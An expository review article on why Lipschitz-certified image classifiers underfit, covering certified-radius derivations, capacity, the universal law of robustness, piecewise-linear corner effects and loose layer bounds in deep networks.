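# Why Lipschitz-certified neural networks underfit, and how capacity can be added under the constraint

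## What a Lipschitz certificate is, and what underfitting means for it

A Lipschitz-certified neural network is a classifier whose scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate as its input changes. From that rate and the scores for an image, one can calculate a distance within which no change to the image alters the predicted class. Researchers developed these networks to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, that make a trained network predict a different class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, that two groups independently described this weakness in 2013 and 2014, and that better attacks defeated many of the defences that followed.

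Training on perturbed images makes attacks harder to find but doesn't prove that untried attacks will fail. Exact verification with a constraint solver gives a proof, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and requires only a single pass through the network. However, networks trained under a tight Lipschitz bound have tended to fit even their training data poorly.

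### Deriving the certificate

Write F(x) for the vector of scores that the network computes for an image x, one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where the bars denote Euclidean (l2) length. If L is at most 1, F is 1-Lipschitz. The constant belongs to the scores and not to the predicted class, which jumps abruptly at a decision boundary.

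The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. To change that prediction, a perturbation has to bring the margin down to zero. How far must it move the image to do so? Take the correct class y and one rival class j. The difference between their scores is the inner product of F(x) with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so if the score vector moves by a distance d, the difference changes by at most √2·d. A perturbation of length ε moves the score vector by at most Lε, and therefore changes the difference by at most √2·Lε. The same holds for every rival, which gives

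certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 2.1 and the runner-up 1.6. The margin is 0.5, and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or 0.354. Researchers in this field usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The image is therefore certified at the first two radii but not at the third, which would need a margin of about 0.6. Doubling every score would raise the margin to 1.0, but it would also raise the Lipschitz constant L to 2, so the radius would stay at 0.354.

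These are small distances. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one number by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step.

Certified robust accuracy, which several of the papers call verified robust accuracy (VRA), is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds the stated one. The definition requires correctness because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy against actual attacks is an upper bound (*LiST*, 2026). An image that fails certification may still be safe, either because the value used for L is too high or because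 L describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space and the network is flatter around that image.

### From layers to a whole network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice people use an upper bound. The bound comes from the composition rule, under which a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of 2, and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together stretch it by at most a factor of 6. The actual maximum may be lower, because the directions the first layer stretches most may not be the ones the second layer stretches most.

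For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions. A square matrix is orthogonal when WᵀW = I, the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Most common activation functions, including ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), are 1-Lipschitz, so they leave the product of the layers' constants unchanged.

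Ordinary training does not control this product. Ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 2 give a product of 1,024, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007. The product is an upper bound, and the true Lipschitz constant could be far smaller, but ordinary networks are often as fragile as the bound implies. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56, a conventional image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

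Regularisation and constraints can both keep a network's Lipschitz constant down, and they give the same certificate. Lipschitz regularisation works through the training loss. In GloRo, the best-known example, each forward pass computes and multiplies the layers' constants to bound how much each rival class could gain within the target radius, and the loss penalises the network wherever a rival could overtake the predicted class. The constant is not fixed in advance, and training lowers it only as far as that helps certification. A Lipschitz constraint instead makes every layer 1-Lipschitz whatever values its parameters take, usually by passing free parameters through a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix. Some recent methods use an optimiser whose updates keep the matrices orthogonal. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable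 Robustness*, regularising the convolutional layers and constraining the dense ones.

### Underfitting, and three meanings of capacity

Underfitting is failure to fit the training objective well, and it shows on the training set. A low test score is not evidence of underfitting, because the network may have fitted its training images perfectly and failed to generalise. That failure is overfitting if test performance worsens while the training fit continues to improve. Robust overfitting is the same pattern in robust or certified accuracy: the network certifies more of its training images but fewer test images. Underfitting and overfitting call for opposite remedies, so a certified accuracy of 67% on test images is of little help in choosing a remedy without the certified accuracy on training images.

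Whether a network underfits also depends on the training objective. Certified training requires a margin as well as a correct answer, so a network can classify every training image correctly and still fall short of the margins. Some set-ups train for a larger margin than the test needs. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) raised the training radius to twice the test radius over the first half of training and kept it there. A network may underfit such an objective and still certify many training images at 36/255.

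Papers on the subject attribute underfitting to a lack of "capacity", a word with at least three meanings. The simplest is the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to certified accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' comparison in *Unlocking*, the SLL network, with 236 million parameters, reached a certified robust accuracy of 65.8% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Their own network reached 64.4% with 5 million parameters and 66.9% with 49 million.

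Capacity can also mean the set of functions that a network can reach under the bound. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that any ordinary network has a finite constant L, and that dividing all its scores by L produces a 1-Lipschitz function with exactly the same predictions. Every decision boundary therefore remains available. The division does not improve the certificates, since the margins shrink by the same factor. The bound restricts how steeply the scores can rise away from the boundary, and hence how large a margin an image close to the boundary can have. An actual architecture is restricted further because training controls the computed product of layer constants, not the true constant. Under a bound of 1, the network cannot reach a function whose true constant is 1 if the only weights that produce it have a product of 5.

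The third meaning of capacity is the fit that training attains, which depends on the loss, the optimiser and the data as well as the architecture. Hu and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense in *A Recipe*, where they define capacity as "ability to fit data" and warn that models with many parameters may still underfit. This is the meaning that matters for certified accuracy, which is measured on the trained network and not on functions that the network could represent but training never finds.

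### The first reports, and the missing training figures

An early report of underfitting came from work on improving generalisation, not on certificates. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) describes experiments that capped the norm of each layer in VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10. With a cap of 2 the network underfitted, and raising the cap improved accuracy until the network began to overfit. The evidence was validation accuracy relative to the best value obtained, not the fit to the training set. A cap of 2 is also very loose for certification, since over nineteen layers it allows the product of the norms to exceed 500,000.

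An experiment with LiResNet made underfitting a central question. Hu and colleagues introduced this residual network, which has linear residual branches, in *Unlocking* to train deeper certified models. They held the width at 256 channels and varied the number of blocks. The certified robust accuracies on test images at 36/255 were as follows:

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
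|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| 24 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 100 and 200 classes, are harder datasets than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, increasing the depth from 12 blocks to 36 added 0.6 percentage points. Width helped more steadily. With 12 blocks, going from 64 channels to 128, 256 and 512 raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 64.6% to 65.6%, 66.3% and 66.9%.

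In *A Recipe*, Hu and colleagues interpreted these results as diminishing returns beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and noted that a network of that size could not even overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. The depth results support the claim of diminishing returns. The width results support it less clearly, because they stop at 512 channels with accuracy still rising. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a much larger certified architecture, similarly says of earlier work in general that the gains from larger models "plateau quickly".

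The claim that the network cannot overfit is harder to check. The result tables in *Unlocking* and in the main text of *A Recipe* contain only test figures, and neither paper reports training accuracy where it makes the claim. Test accuracy would plateau if the network underfitted, but also if it had fitted its training images and needed more data to generalise better. Certified accuracy on the unaugmented training images, at the same radius, would distinguish the two cases. *Unlocking* also suggests that the problem varies with the set-up. Hu and colleagues found Tiny-ImageNet "easy to overfit" and added extra augmentation for it. They also report that an alternative loss with a fixed margin needed weaker augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting, and that these adjustments could lead to robust overfitting instead.

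A Lipschitz bound alone does not prevent a network from fitting its training set. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which can only be memorised. This accuracy did not require any margin, however, and the margins may have been minute. The same paper also plots training and validation accuracy for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at several settings of the loss's temperature, a factor that multiplies the scores and so has the same effect as changing L. At low temperatures the two curves lay close together and levelled off early, which shows underfitting directly, and changing the loss was enough to remove it.

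Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, contradict the underfitting account more directly. They conclude that architectures built for robustness are "expressive enough to robustly overfit the training data", and that the problem is too little data. Their networks used different layers and a different loss from LiResNet, and their evaluation runs usually lasted 3,000 epochs (passes through the training set), compared with 800 for LiResNet on CIFAR-10, so each finding could be true of the networks studied. Still, their result shows that certified training does not necessarily cause underfitting.

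Underfitting has five candidate causes. Robust classification may need a larger network than ordinary classification does. Looseness in the layer bounds may compound with depth, and constrained layers may be hard to optimise. The loss may balance accuracy and margin poorly. The training set may have too many hard images or too few images overall.

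## Whether an accurate and smooth classifier exists, and how large it must be

A larger network can help only if some function is both accurate and smooth enough to certify. Such a function almost certainly exists for the training images of the standard datasets, and one can write it down without a neural network. It is much harder to say how many parameters a network needs to represent it, or whether training would find it.

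### A classifier built from distances

Take two classes of training images, A and B, and suppose that every image in A lies at least 2r from every image in B. Write d_A(x) for the distance from x to the nearest image in A, and d_B(x) for the distance to the nearest image in B. Define a single score

f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / 2,

and predict A where f is positive and B where it is negative.

If x moves by a distance δ, its distance to any fixed image changes by at most δ, by the triangle inequality. So d_A and d_B each change by at most δ, their difference by at most 2δ, and f by at most δ. That makes f 1-Lipschitz. At an image in A, d_A is zero and d_B is at least 2r, so f is at least r, and a perturbation has to be at least r long to bring it down to zero. The same reasoning covers B with the signs reversed. The classifier therefore gets every training image right and certifies each one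 at radius r. (With one score in place of a vector of scores, the certified radius is simply |f|/L, without the factor √2.)

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) extends the construction to any number of classes by computing the input's distance to each class and choosing the class with the smallest distance. The paper also measures how far apart the classes lie in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a restricted set of ImageNet classes. It measures distance in the l∞ norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

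| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Separation needed (twice the usual l∞ attack radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

The construction needs a separation of twice the attack radius, and all four datasets exceed it after a few images are removed. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one image that was mostly noise.

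The table does not quite prove that the data are separated widely enough for l2 certificates. The l2 distance between two images is never smaller than their l∞ distance, so the CIFAR-10 figure guarantees an l2 separation of 0.212 and a radius r of 0.106, which is less than the smallest standard radius, 36/255 or 0.141. But the l2 distance could be as low as 0.212 only if two photographs differed in only one of their 3,072 numbers. If they also differed by four of the 255 brightness steps in all the others, the distance would be about 0.89, enough for the largest standard radius, 108/255. The real l2 separation is therefore very unlikely to be too small.

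Overlapping classes are a poor explanation for low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had suggested that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, constructed a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that example overlap, and that the result holds only for perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means. Neither condition matches the image datasets.

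However, the distance classifier doesn't help with new images. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for all images that could occur in each class, but they acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets. If f is built from training images alone, it assigns a new image to the class of the nearest training image in pixel space, which is a poor way to recognise photographs.

Prach and Lampert show that the difficulty isn't always specific to this function. They define a family of data distributions in which one feature always has the same sign as the label, but is so small that a perturbation can set it to zero. An ordinary learner can use that feature to reach perfect accuracy on future data, but a robust classifier can't rely on it and has to learn from examples how the other features relate to the label. For every distribution in the family there is a classifier with 100%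 robust accuracy, yet they derive a lower bound on the average error under attack of classifiers learned from data. Robust learning can therefore be impossible from the available data even when a robust classifier exists and ordinary learning generalises well.

Yang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarially perturbed images. Under attack at l∞ radius 0.031, one network classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 44% of the test images, so it had fitted a robust objective and failed to generalise. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to a related method called TRADES narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 points to 26 and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. Withstanding an attack is easier than obtaining a certificate, so a network with a hard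 Lipschitz bound may still underfit where these networks did not.

### Rescaling, and where the margin comes in

Béthune and colleagues' rescaling argument also shows that the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone does not reduce clean accuracy. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii, so an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy has a 1-Lipschitz version with the same accuracy and certificates. The loss of accuracy comes from also requiring useful margins.

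For two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score, Brau and colleagues note that the margin at x, meaning the size of the score, never exceeds the distance from x to the decision boundary. This is because the score is zero at the nearest boundary point and can change by at most the distance between that point and x. A rescaled ordinary network usually stays far below this limit, because its score is divided by a constant L set by the steepest place anywhere in the input space, so the score rises only slowly everywhere else.

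One can do better without moving the boundary by using the distance to it as the score. Leino (2023) proves this for any number of classes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*. If d(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, the predicted class gets the score d(x) and every other class gets zero. The difference between any two scores is then 1-Lipschitz. The only case that needs care is a pair of points x and x′ with different predictions. The straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, so d(x) + d(x′) is at most the distance from x to a plus the distance from a to x′, which is the distance between x and x′. With these scores, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary at every point. A single global Lipschitz constant is therefore enough for a perfect certificate if one is free to choose the function.

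In *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use these results to argue that when classes are separated, there is no theoretical trade-off between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification. This is correct as a claim about which functions exist, but it doesn't address whether a particular architecture can represent such a function or whether training will find it.

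A perfect certificate also can't make up for a boundary that is too close to the images. Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56 changed its prediction within about 0.07 of one CIFAR-10 image, so no scores with that boundary could certify the image at 0.141. Certified training has to move the boundary away from the images and make the score rise at close to the full permitted rate. These aims can conflict with accuracy when the loss has a large target margin. If two images of different classes lie a distance s apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than s, since a boundary has to pass between them. No network can reach a target radius above s/2 on both images, and the temperature of the loss affects how much accuracy the network loses when trained toward such a target.

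### The law of robustness

The distance classifier has to store the training set. For CIFAR-10 that means 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, or 153.6 million numbers. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that under certain conditions no smooth function can fit the data using many fewer numbers. Their theorem concerns n independent training examples, each with a d-dimensional input x and a label y between −1 and 1. The theorem has three premises.

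1. Label noise: the label is partly random even when one knows the input. The average variance of y given x, written σ², is above zero.
2. Isoperimetry: every L-Lipschitz function of a random input stays close to its mean. The probability that it deviates by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property when scaled to a size of about 1. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
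3. Bounded parameters: the functions under consideration have p real parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters makes only a limited change in the function.

Then, with high probability, every function f in the class that brings the mean squared training error down to σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Solving n equations ordinarily takes about n parameters. If f must also have a Lipschitz constant of order 1, the number of parameters p has to be of order nd, where d is the dimension.

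The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and fix one L-Lipschitz function before seeing them. By isoperimetry, its values cluster around their mean, so it can't often be near both +1 and −1. For a constant share of the examples, it matches the label with probability about exp(−d/L²), so it matches all n labels with probability about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. Finely rounding the parameters approximates a class with p bounded parameters by a finite set of functions, with log N about p. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

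Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is close to the best possible. One can place at each training input a smooth bump whose height is the label and which falls to zero before it reaches any other input. The sum of the bumps fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and uses n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions. This brings the inputs closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant grows at the rate given by the law.

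The law depends on label noise. Without it, the class might contain a small, smooth function that labels every point correctly, and no lower bound could hold. The law therefore describes how large a smooth model must be to fit the random part of the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level avoids this requirement.

The bounded-parameter premise excludes functions that store unlimited information in a few very large weights. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this premise is necessary for networks of three or more layers. For two-layer networks on Gaussian data, the law was originally conjectured without any limit on the weights. Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that Shmalo proved that version in 2026 for continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor.

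Isoperimetry is the hardest premise to check on photographs, and dropping it weakens the bound. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped it and obtained a bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded distribution, without the factor d. For CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, √(n/p) falls below 1 once a network has more than 50,000 parameters. They also derived a bound of order n^(1/d), which doesn't depend on the number of parameters and comes to 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Neither bound restricts a modern network. Peter shows that the rate √(nd/p) still holds under a weaker form of concentration than isoperimetry, provided the number of parameters, with its logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times n. For 50,000 images that is about 3 million, fewer than most certified networks have.

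### Reading the law for CIFAR-10

Read literally, the law seems to fit the history of certified networks rather well. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so √(nd/p) equals 1 for a network with that many parameters. It is 5.5 for the smaller LiResNet, which has 5 million parameters, and 1.8 for the one with 49 million. Certified networks now include models of 64 to 512 million parameters, for which it falls from 1.5 to 0.55. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that certified networks underfitted because they had fewer than 154 million parameters.

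Bubeck and Sellke tried a comparison of this kind and called it highly speculative. In published experiments on MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and predicted that MNIST would require one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The MNIST experiments measured test accuracy under l∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and the l2 Lipschitz constant.

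For CIFAR-10, the result depends almost entirely on the values chosen for the quantities that the simple formula leaves out. Effective dimension alone can change it by a factor of 75. Photographs do not vary freely in all 3,072 directions, and Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, nd would be 2 million, and even the smallest LiResNet has more parameters than that.

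The noise level also affects the required number of parameters. If labels are +1 or −1 and 1% of them are wrong, σ² is about 0.04. Since ε can't exceed σ², the factor ε/σ is at most 0.2, which divides the required number of parameters by at least 25.

Peter's version of the theorem has explicit constants, which show how weak the proven bound is. It multiplies the square root by ε/512. Even if ε is at its maximum of 1, the constant c is 1 and the logarithmic factor is ignored, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 590 parameters. The theorem also requires nε² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 50,000 images, that rules out any ε below about 0.48, so the theorem does not apply to a dataset with a few per cent of wrong labels. Peter did not try to optimise these constants, and the true ones may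 be much better.

The units may matter most. The law assumes inputs of size about 1, but with pixel values from 0 to 1, the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of √3,072, or about 55. If scores run from −1 to 1, a radius of 36/255 permits a slope of 1/0.141, or about 7, per unit of pixel distance. Shrinking the images by a factor of 55 to match the law raises this slope to about 390, and setting √(nd/p) equal to 390 gives p ≈ 1,000. Real images are not spread evenly through the cube, as this calculation assumes, and Bubeck and Sellke note that tighter clusters would behave as if they had more dimensions. Still, the result suggests that nd parameters are needed for margins comparable to the size of the data, which are hundreds of times larger than the radii researchers certify.

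This also resolves an apparent conflict with Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network, which memorised random labels on CIFAR-100. The law assumes labels of a fixed size, whereas a network that only has to score the right class highest by a tiny margin can do so with a correspondingly small slope.

For classifiers with several scores, Peter's bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant weakens by a factor of the square root of the number of outputs, about 3.2 for ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the image. Peter also describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary, which is closer to what a certificate measures. For a classifier that fits all n examples, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. This bound stops restricting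 the distance at p ≈ n√d, about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10, which is a critical size some 55 times smaller than nd.

Even if the threshold were sharp, having that many parameters would be necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, these models stay sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they have, while another type of model becomes robust at about nd parameters. Whether enough parameters produced a smooth fit therefore depended on the architecture. If a certified network with 512 million parameters underfits CIFAR-10, the law can't be the reason.

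The theorem also doesn't explain why a network's error stays far above the noise level, because it only limits how smoothly a model can fit the noise in the labels. If a network fails to certify a quarter of its training images, and wrong labels could account for only a small part of those failures, something else is causing the underfitting.

The law also explains little about the effect of depth. Bubeck and Sellke's general bound for a network of D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), which would favour deep networks over wide ones, but the dependence on D almost disappears when the product of the layers' norms is controlled, as certified training is designed to do. The disappointing results from adding layers therefore need another explanation.

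### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

Leino identifies a need for capacity that does not depend on label noise or the number of training images, and that arises even when the decision boundary is ideal. Most certified networks use activations such as ReLU or MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. These activations make the network piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the scores are linear functions of the input within each one. Leino measures capacity by the number of regions, which can be larger in a network with more units.

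Leino takes K to be the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, so no factor √2 appears, and a point only just qualifies for a certificate at radius ε when its margin equals εK. These points form a level curve of the margin, which in a piecewise-linear network consists of straight segments or flat facets. The points at true distance ε from the boundary can instead form a curved shape, such as an arc around a corner of the boundary.

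In Leino's two-dimensional example, the score is max(x₁, x₂) and its sign determines the class. The negative class fills the lower-left quadrant, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The point (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is 1.13ε from the nearest boundary point, the origin, so it is robust at radius ε. But its score is 0.8ε, so it cannot be certified at that radius. The same is true of every point that lies inside the square of side ε at the corner but outside the circle of radius ε around the origin.

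In two dimensions these points make up 21% of the square. Where d perpendicular faces meet, the square becomes a d-dimensional cube. By Leino's formula, the circular part fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions and only 0.25% in ten. In high dimensions, almost every point in the cube is therefore robust but uncertified, and some lie as far as √d·ε from the boundary.

Adding pieces to the score reduces the loss. The score max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) has the same boundary and still has Lipschitz constant 1, but the new piece cuts off the corner of the level curve. The farthest uncertified point is now 1.08ε from the boundary instead of 1.41ε. With seven evenly spaced directions, the excess over ε falls below 1%. In high dimensions, covering a rounded corner to the same accuracy takes many more flat facets.

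To test this in training, Leino generated two-dimensional data in which the points of one class follow the corner at exactly the distance that a perfect certificate would allow. Two hidden units are enough to represent the ideal boundary. Leino used GloRo, a method of Lipschitz regularisation, to train networks with one hidden layer of 2, 20 or 200 units. The 20-unit network certified more points than the hand-built two-unit solution, but still far from all of them. Only the 200-unit network came close to 100% certified robust accuracy.

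The hundredfold increase applies to this example, and Leino warns against extrapolating from it. Even here, a smaller increase would probably be enough, since seven linear pieces almost suffice in theory. A single hidden layer of paired sorting units can't directly take the maximum of seven values, and training may not find the smallest solution. A real classifier needs to round only the corners near actual images. The number and sharpness of these corners in a CIFAR-10 network are unknown, so we can't say how much the effect lowers certified accuracy in practice.

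The small networks flattened the corner of the right-angled boundary rather than keeping it and leaving robust points uncertified. They did so because a blunter corner loses less in certification, but it also makes the boundary less accurate. Leino suggests that the limitation may therefore show up as an underfitted model with low clean accuracy, which is typical of certified networks. Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack would miss most of this loss, because lower clean accuracy reduces both.

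A drawback of adding units is that the network could still fail to certify a test image that it classifies correctly and robustly. Training favors rounding corners near training images, and the test image may lie near a corner that stayed sharp. Leino proves that using a local Lipschitz constant, measured only around the image in question, does not solve the problem either. Leino's preferred remedy is a smooth activation function that also preserves the length of gradients, so that the level curves can bend without extra pieces.

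All of this assumes a tight bound. In the hand-built example, the product of the layers' norms equals the true Lipschitz constant, so no point goes uncertified because of a loose estimate. If the estimate for a deep network is higher than its true constant, the network loses additional certificates.

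## How loose layer bounds waste capacity as depth grows

The product of the layer bounds exceeds a network's true Lipschitz constant whenever consecutive layers stretch different directions. For example, a linear layer with matrix diag(1, 0.1) keeps the first of two numbers and shrinks the second to a tenth, while a layer with matrix diag(0.1, 1) does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Applied in sequence, they shrink both numbers to a tenth, so the true constant is 0.1. Certified radii calculated from the product are therefore ten times smaller than those calculated from the true constant.

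The gap also restricts training. Multiplying one of these matrices by ten would give a network with a true constant of 1 but a product bound of 10. A training method that holds the product at 1 excludes those weights, even though the true constant is within the limit. This is harmless here because two identity matrices compute the same function with a product of 1. With an activation function between the layers, there may be no such substitute, and the method then excludes some functions that meet the limit.

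The excess multiplies with depth. If the bound for each of 12 layers is 10% too high, the bound for the whole network is 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times the true constant, and every certified radius shrinks by the same factor. An image that would have a certified radius of 108/255 under the true constant gets about 34/255 and fails even the smallest standard test. Over 36 layers the factor is 31. With an excess of 1% per layer, the factor would be 1.13 over 12 layers and 1.43 over 36, so slightly tighter layer bounds make a large difference in a deep network.

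The spectral norm is the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary linear layer, and the excess in the network's bound comes from composing the layers. Orthogonal matrices avoid this excess because they preserve the length of every vector, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. *LipNeXt* cites the resulting tight bound as the reason orthogonal matrices are fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks.

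### Computing a layer's bound by power iteration

A layer without an orthogonality constraint needs a calculation of its spectral norm. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), who introduced GloRo in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use power iteration, which needs only repeated multiplication by the layer's matrix W and its transpose:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv. The length of u is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
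3. Compute Wᵀu, rescale it to length 1 and make it the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so after rescaling, v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest singular value. For W = diag(1, 0.5) and a starting vector with equal entries, the successive estimates are 0.791, 0.978 and 0.999, and the correct value is 1. For a convolutional layer, a convolution performs step 2 and a transposed convolution performs step 3, so there is no need to write out the layer's very large matrix.

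The estimates approach the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small for a valid certificate. This matters less during training. Leino and colleagues ran five rounds per training step for their main networks and kept v from one step to the next, because the weights change only slightly between steps. Before certifying any image, they ran the iteration to convergence once, since the weights were then fixed.

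### Why ReLU cannot use the full slope

Even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, the activation functions can make the bound loose. The slope of a score at an image is the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes this gradient by passing it from the output back through each layer. In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so if one layer shortens it, no other layer can restore the lost length. A layer that leaves the length unchanged is called gradient norm preserving.

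ReLU lacks this property because it zeroes the gradient at units with negative inputs. If the gradient (0.6, 0.8) reaches two ReLU units and the second has a negative input, the gradient becomes (0.6, 0) and its length falls from 1 to 0.6. If each of 12 layers shortened the gradient by 10%, the slope would fall from 1 to 0.28, but the certificate would still use a slope of 1. The ideal score, the distance to the decision boundary, has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so a network with such losses cannot match it.

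Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved a formal version of this observation in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Their theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

The proof starts at the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the units below it. Let wᵢ be the weight on unit i and φ′ᵢ the slope of that unit's activation, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight vector has length at most 1, so for the gradient to have length 1, the sum of wᵢ²(1 − φ′ᵢ²) must be zero. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit therefore either has zero weight or has an activation slope of 1 almost everywhere, which makes it linear. The last two layers then combine into one linear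 layer, and repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

The absolute value |x| has slope ±1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to at most 1 can have such slopes only if it is linear, so it can't represent |x|. The usual construction, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling the weights down to satisfy the constraint gives |x|/2, which has half the margin at every point.

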